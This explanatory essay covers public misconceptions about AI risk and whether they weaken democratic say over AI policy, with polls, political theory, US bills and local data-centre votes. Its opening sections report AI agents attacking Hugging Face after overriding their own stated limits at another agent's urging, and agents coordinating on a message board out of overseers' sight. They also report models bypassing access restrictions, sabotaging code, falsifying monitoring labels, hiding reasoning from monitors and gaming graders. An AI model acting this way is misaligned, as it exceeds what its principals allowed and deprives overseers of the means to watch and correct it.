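The common belief that AI can only do what humans tell it to do understates the danger. In its own description of July, OpenAI said agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A METR report of May 2026, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

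If choosing a model's rewards counts as telling it what to do, the belief is nearly always true but no longer comforting, because people can then "tell" a machine to do things they never thought of. Anthropic's four incidents fit the picture better than OpenAI's. In them, Claude was taking a test of its hacking skills and had been told that none of it was real, so much of the blame belongs to whoever connected it to the internet.

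Smaller examples come from everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says these had minimal real-world effects.

People who hold this picture tend to blame the person who wrote the prompt. They are partly right, since better instructions helped make break-ins much rarer when OpenAI repeated its test. But one agent wrote that its task was to attack the test's target, not Hugging Face, and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It understood the limit, and then went past it when another agent told it to go ahead.

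The picture of a system that can always be switched off is less distorted, because people did eventually stop the agents. But to do that they had to notice what was happening, understand it and have a working switch, and each of these failed at some point in 2026.

An off switch helps only if someone knows the system is misbehaving. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in late May. The people who fixed a related breakdown in early July accidentally erased the board without realising what it meant, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

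In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet again. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient. Still, OpenAI did manage to pause its training. A faulty shutdown system is a different problem from a model that resists shutdown, and much easier to repair.

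Trouble may become harder to notice. Many monitoring systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and OpenAI believes such a system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than an earlier model. So it is sensible to want an off switch, but a mistake to assume that one already exists and will always work.

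### Certain doom and pure hype

People who think AI will certainly destroy humanity often understand the cause of misalignment better than people who aren't worried at all. Many of them know that training can produce goals nobody intended, and research from 2026 gives them new arguments. If a model learns to please its grader, further training may only teach it when to behave, and it may do well on safety tests because it is trying to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues consider both possible and expect the tendency to please graders to grow as companies do more of this kind of training.

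There is also evidence that people can reduce misalignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

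However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests can measure. A pessimist can accept all their results and reply that the dangerous failures will be the ones nobody can measure, in systems that understand the tests better than the testers do. One of the main disagreements among researchers is whether success on measurable problems will carry over to those failures. While that remains unsettled, it is reasonable to estimate the risk as high but not to be sure of disaster.

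Believing that catastrophe is certain also weakens support for preventing it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and their proposal to stop the race to superintelligence depends on that condition. A reader who remembers only "everyone dies" has no reason to support that proposal or any other.

At the other extreme, some people think the danger is just a sales pitch. Companies may well gain from warning about their products, but the order of events in July doesn't look like a publicity stunt. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. A company trying to promote its technology would be unlikely to reveal that it had lost track of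 it for a week.

The evidence is not fully independent. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood, limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July, and supplied the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts they used. But Hugging Face had already published an analysis using evidence from its own systems. The problem also extends beyond one developer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

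Sceptics are right that researchers designed the blackmail scenario to produce dramatic results, that the July agents ran without the usual safeguards, and that most of the known incidents did little damage. They are also right to want evidence from people who don't work for AI companies. That demand is useful as long as it can be met, but an outside investigation won't persuade someone who has already decided that every incident is marketing.

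### Which pictures come out worst

The table puts the most distorted pictures first. "No claim" means that the picture doesn't try to explain why an AI would misbehave.

| Picture | Cause | Evidence | Conditions | Likelihood | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine that wakes up conscious | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed | Wrong |
| The program that only does what it was told | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
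| The robot that hates us | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Disputed | Partly right |
| Pure hype | No claim | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Certain doom | Mostly right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The system that can always be switched off | No claim | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |

The picture of the conscious machine is wrong on four questions, and that of the obedient program is wrong on three. The next three pictures are wrong on two each, so the order of those three means little. The picture of the off switch is wrong on only one.

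The top two places are fairly secure. If likelihood counted double, the obedient program would tie with the conscious machine, but both would still rank above the others. The ranking depends much more on using the strong version of each picture. The weaker claim that "a conscious AI would be more dangerous" is a disputed opinion that nearly half of the surveyed researchers share, and it would not belong at the top of any list of distortions.

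These verdicts are also judgements, and nobody has checked whether a panel of AI researchers would agree with them. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own systems, often during tests with weakened safeguards. A well-documented case of a deployed model resisting shutdown would move the off switch up the table. Several years of capable agents working without serious incidents would make the pictures that understate the danger seem more accurate.

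## Do mistaken beliefs weaken the public's claim to decide how AI is governed?

Mistaken beliefs about AI weaken the public's claim to settle the details of AI policy more than its claim to set the general direction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who fear a vengeful robot and people who fear a badly chosen training goal can both have good reason to want such standards, but they have less reason to agree on what inspectors should look for or when a government should stop a model.

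### What makes a decision legitimate?

A decision has democratic legitimacy if it is rightful because the people it governs had a fair part in making it. People also call government decisions legitimate for other reasons. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf separates input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between the vote and the result, including whether officials work openly, answer for their decisions and listen to the people affected.

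Suppose Congress made companies get a licence before releasing an advanced AI model. The law would have input legitimacy if voters had elected politicians who promised it, and output legitimacy if it prevented disasters at a reasonable cost. It would have throughput legitimacy if the regulator published its reasons and heard from people outside the industry. A law can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. For example, engineers might write rules that work well but that nobody voted for.

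If people misunderstand what they are voting for, the vote may not express what they want. It may also produce rules that don't work, such as a ban on conscious AI meant to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face. False beliefs do less direct harm to the decision-making process, because officials can publish their reasons whatever the public believes. But officials may be less careful if they think nobody can tell a good reason from a bad one.

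### The case against a misinformed public

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to "the pictures in our heads", because the real world is too large and complicated to know directly. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he concluded that ordinary citizens can't direct policy and can at most take sides between groups of insiders when a problem becomes a crisis.

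Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used surveys that put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers changed so much that Converse thought only a minority had a real opinion, while the rest answered as if tossing a coin. He later called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of the instability, since even a person with a firm opinion may answer a vague question differently each time.

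In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that public ignorance is a moral objection to democracy. If a jury convicts someone without listening to the evidence, the defendant has a legitimate complaint, even if the verdict is right. Elections also force decisions on people who didn't agree to them, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to a competent electorate. He considers epistocracy, a system that gives knowledgeable people more political power, for instance through extra votes.

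Applied to AI, the argument would go like this:

1. The public can authorise a policy only if people roughly understand the problem it is meant to solve.
2. Most people have a mistaken picture of how AI works and how it could go wrong.
3. Many of them would want different rules if their picture were accurate.
4. Therefore, what people want now can't authorise AI policy.

The Searchlight and Wisconsin surveys give good evidence that many people have a mistaken picture of how AI works. The weakest step in the argument for discounting their views on governance is the claim that they would want different rules if they knew better. If a false belief doesn't change what someone chooses, it gives us little reason to disregard the choice.

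### Why voters may not need to understand AI

John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Likewise, engineers know more about why a chatbot flatters people, but its users are better placed to say whether the flattery has hurt them. Dewey's argument works well for harms people have already felt, such as losing a job or paying a higher electricity bill, but it is much weaker for a loss of control over AI, because people can't report from experience on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

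David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what I should eat without having any right to force me to eat it. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who counts as wise. They would certainly disagree about AI, since researchers differ widely on the chance of a catastrophe, and many of the people who know the most about the latest models work for the companies that the rules would restrain. But on Estlund's theory, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so a public that was badly wrong in the same direction would still be a problem.

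Voters may also be able to choose sensibly without knowing much. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated proposals about insurance. Arthur Lupia analysed an exit poll for *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994) and found that voters who knew little about the proposals voted much like well-informed voters if they knew what the insurance industry wanted. A voter could judge an AI bill the same way, by looking at who supports it.

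This shortcut is harder to use for AI, because AI companies disagree about how much oversight they want and industry money has gone to both sides in elections. Shortcuts don't always make up for missing knowledge either. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated that the party in power did almost five percentage points better in six US presidential elections than it would have if voters had been fully informed. Individual mistakes therefore don't always cancel out, and they are especially unlikely to if many people are wrong about AI in the same way.

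### Would people want different rules if they understood AI better?

Several findings suggest that support for regulating AI doesn't depend much on how people picture it. Quinnipiac's question included a drawback, slower development, and still only 9 percent were opposed. In summer 2026, Rutgers University found that majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation of AI, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in favor. Since 56 percent of Republicans were also confident that AI would act in the public interest, at least 13 percent of them must have held both views.

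Democrats and Republicans also agree on some of the aims. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that they were about equally likely to say the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) likewise describes AI as a non-polarised issue, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

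The way views vary with knowledge also counts against the argument. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to see possible extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. If everyone else came to share their view, support for limits would rise. The survey's measure of knowledge was flawed, but the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that changing how people see AI may not change the policies they want.

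One reason may be that people with very different ideas of what AI is can want the same rule. Independent testing makes sense to someone who sees AI as a faulty product, a tool of greedy owners or a machine with its own aims. But a rule they all support may not address each person's concern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when talking to the Associated Press about AI, in an article published by Fortune, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could support safety standards for either reason, but a truck that passed every safety test would still put him out of work.

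The phrase "independent safety standards" also leaves the hardest choices open. People who support such standards may disagree about who should write them, how dangerous a model has to be to fail, and whether failing should mean a fine or a ban. Quinnipiac's respondents divided when they had to choose between stopping and slowing development. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, the parties differed on how much priority the government should give to competing with other countries and to protecting the environment. A rule that delayed American models by six months while Chinese companies carried on would probably test the agreement between the parties.

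Polls can make agreement look more specific than it is. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American people, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose billionaires over the public. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York politician whom AI industry donors had spent heavily to defeat. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. People can think the public should decide without wanting to spend much time on the decision themselves.

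A correct understanding of AI therefore matters more as the question becomes more specific. Two people could give the same answer to a Quinnipiac poll and then write very different laws. A person who thinks AI only follows orders might want an inspector to check who is allowed to use a model. Someone who knows that training can reward the wrong behaviour would also want the inspector to look at the training.

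### What happens when people learn more?

The March 2026 survey at a Harvard book talk gives some idea of how quickly opinions about AI risk can change. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the moderator for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose by about 6 points. The abstract of the study by Kestin and Soares reports the median, which rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median could rise that much if a few people near the middle moved up, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent.

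On the survey question closest to policy, overall agreement barely changed. Before the talk, 93 percent of these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Afterwards 96 percent did, although the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. Many of them did not think catastrophe was likely. Before the talk, 43 percent put the chance below 40 percent, so at least 36 percent of the audience gave such an estimate and still agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. This fits the idea that people can agree on a general goal without agreeing on the danger, but with 93 percent already in favour, support had little room to grow.

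The people who chose to attend also didn't represent Harvard's students, let alone the public. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priorities, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.3. The two groups had given similar estimates before the talk, and the newcomers' were higher afterwards. The newcomers may have caught up with the arguments, or they may not yet have heard the best replies. The survey didn't test what anyone had learned, so it can't show whether people understood the arguments better or were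 only persuaded by them.

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to avoid these problems. Organisers survey a random sample of people, then give them briefing materials checked by experts with different views. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question specialists and answer the survey again. Ideally, the organisers also survey a similar group that took no part, to account for changes in opinion caused by outside news. A citizens' assembly or jury is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations.

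In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects, and they were willing to accept humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were dealing with a chatbot. But Meta, which builds chatbots, had commissioned the poll, and the questions were mostly about how chatbots should behave. Even with perfectly balanced briefing materials, the poll couldn't have shown whether participants thought companies should build much more powerful systems.

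British citizens' juries are a better example of how discussion can make a general principle more precise. In 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that most jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing a stroke. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought an explanation was at least as important. Many people would agree in a poll that AI should explain its decisions, but the jurors worked out when they would give up an explanation for greater accuracy.

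In 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium also met over three weekends to discuss AI and write recommendations for the European Union. None of these events was mainly about AI escaping human control. They suggest that ordinary people can deal with difficult questions about AI if they have time and help, but they don't show whether a better understanding of misalignment would change the rules people want.

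### Can people consent to risks that the companies describe?

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation after hearing about the risks only from the surgeon, who earns more by operating. The patient's consent still counts, but it becomes doubtful if the surgeon leaves out something important and the patient can't get a second opinion. AI companies are in a similar position to the surgeon because they run most of the tests on their most advanced models and choose which results to publish.

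AI companies don't seem to control what the public thinks. The warnings of September 2026 had little visible effect on polls, and 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people can still rely on a source they distrust for facts that nobody else has.

The companies may have more influence on the choice of remedies. The first proposal in Dario Amodei's September essay was access for outside evaluators. The day after it appeared, Senator Schiff, a California Democrat, cited warnings from "AI experts and industry executives" as a reason to legislate in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

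Independent monitors may still be a good idea, and companies aren't the only ones who have suggested them. Schiff had also been hearing about the danger for years, and his later bill goes well beyond monitoring: it would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. But if pollsters ask people whether they approve of a remedy that companies proposed and politicians adopted, a large majority in favour doesn't show that people would have chosen it over one the companies dislike.

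Research on competing frames suggests that hearing from the other side helps. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read arguments about subjects such as limits on urban growth. A strong argument on one side moved opinion, but equally strong arguments on both sides largely cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument didn't help it much against a strong one. One of the weak arguments was that voters weren't competent to decide. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they found that when people heard the two sides some time apart, the more recent message often had more influence. The order in which people hear arguments about AI could therefore matter as well as the balance between them.

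Many people and groups, from President Trump to the campaign groups, offer competing views on AI, although a reply from critics hardly changed support for a pause in YouGov's 2023 experiment. They can check an argument without special access, but they can't easily check evidence that only a company has. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on transcripts from OpenAI. Giving outsiders a legal right to inspect such evidence would do more for informed consent than publishing more opinion pieces.

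### When does a difference in values look like ignorance?

AI experts are more positive about AI than the public is, but *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), published in the journal *AI & Society* in April, gives a reason to doubt that the public would agree with them if it knew more. The study compares 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". Each person judged 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely, risky and useful they were, and on how good or bad they were overall.

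Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, reports that in their overall judgement the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while experts gave risk only a third as much weight as benefit.

This could produce disagreement even if both groups accepted the same facts. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system for deciding court cases has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 5 (invented numbers). Leaving out the other parts of the statistical model, the overall value would be

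value = benefit − weight × risk.

The public uses a weight of one half and gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the system looks slightly bad to them. The experts use a weight of one third and get 2 − 1.67 = 0.33, so it looks slightly good to them. Teaching the public more about how the system works wouldn't remove this difference, because neither side has made a factual mistake.

Both groups gave benefits more weight than risks, so neither was ruled by fear. Petrova (2026) also reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that experts put potential benefits ahead of hazards. A poll of overall feelings alone would not have shown the difference in weights.

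Some of the gap could still come from ignorance. Experts may be right that certain harms are unlikely, and people who picture AI as a database may underestimate how useful it could be. But experts' lower estimates of risk aren't necessarily more accurate for everyone. The analysis used a question about risk to the respondent personally. The researchers had also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk. A professor and a warehouse worker could give different answers about the risk of losing a job to AI, and both could be right. People who like AI are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

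*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a revised version of the same study, finds more agreement on medical diagnosis and more tension over AI that makes legal or political decisions. The British juries made a similar distinction between medicine and justice after five days of learning about AI, which suggests that resistance to AI judges doesn't come only from misunderstanding. In the United States, Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure.

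One way to tell a value from a mistake is to ask what would change the person's mind. If Ana opposes AI judges because she thinks they look up verdicts in a database, she would have to reconsider once someone explained how they work. If she opposes them because she thinks a human being should answer for every prison sentence, that explanation wouldn't affect her reason. Experts know more about how an AI judge would reach its verdicts, but they have no special authority on whether somebody should have to answer for them.

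Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that experts and the public differ widely in their enthusiasm and predictions about AI, but that both want more personal control over it.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

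| Bill | Stage | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

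The provisions the three bills share are close to what most Americans say they want, and their sponsors' reasons don't depend on the most distorted pictures of AI. A release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes the California Democrat as saying that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". That accurately describes what happened in 2026. Schiff's phrase "science fiction come to life" is more likely to bring killer robots to mind, but the example beside it was of AI agents working together outside their developers' control, which had also happened.

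The differences between the bills are harder for the public to authorise. Most people have probably never considered whether the government should limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or whether it should test models itself. Mistaken beliefs about AI could also lead someone to choose the wrong bill. People who think AI becomes dangerous when a company releases it may believe that approval before release is enough. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a rule that applied only to releases would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company used a model internally. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which might still be too late, although the power to order an emergency halt would start much sooner.

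Well-informed people disagree about such details too. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats then introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures (Policy Gradients). By December, the bill had lost both this provision and the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original version. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Politicians can agree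 that AI needs oversight and still fail to pass a law because they disagree about overriding state laws.

Voters don't have to settle all of this themselves. They elect representatives to do it, and a fair process matters most at that stage. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat behind the SAFE AI Act, said its sponsors were seeking advice from experts and safety leaders before completing the text. Public hearings, and perhaps a citizens' jury on the most disputed provisions, would help give people outside those groups a say. Having no law could also be less democratic than having one that few voters understand. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Without a law, the government might exercise similar control over AI with less public debate and fewer limits on its power.

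Americans don't especially trust either party to decide these questions for them. In Labow's report, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. This weakens the idea that voters can choose a party and leave the details to it.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters decided some questions about AI's infrastructure directly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and ten other measures, and rejected 13 measures that would have supported data centres. Nine of these 40 results were not binding. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of voters in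 Joliet, Illinois, voted against data centres for AI, but that vote was only advice to the city council.

Mistaken beliefs about misalignment do little to weaken these votes. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about electricity bills and pollution, and a demand for a say in what gets built nearby. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Much as in Dewey's example of the shoe, a resident doesn't need to know how a language model predicts words to object to a higher bill.

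Residents can still be wrong about other facts, such as how much a data centre would add to their bills. The votes also shouldn't count as a national verdict on AI. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many came from places where opponents were already organised. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters overall rejected data centre development, but opposition in the rest of the country could be considerably lower. Data centres also run most other internet services, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day could vote against one because of its noise.

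It isn't clear how much the subject mattered to voters elsewhere. Miller cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The September poll put AI last among 13 issues, but the two results may be compatible. Many people will call something a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly, and data centres may have mattered to some voters who didn't care much about AI.

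The votes have strong input legitimacy as decisions about land and local services, because people who would live near the data centres voted on specific proposals. They have less as decisions about AI, because most of the people who would use the data centres had no vote, and neither did people in other towns, even if a company then moves its data centre next to them. Some of the measures are easy to revise. Three towns in Maine chose six-month moratoriums, so voters there can soon reconsider if they misjudged the costs or benefits.
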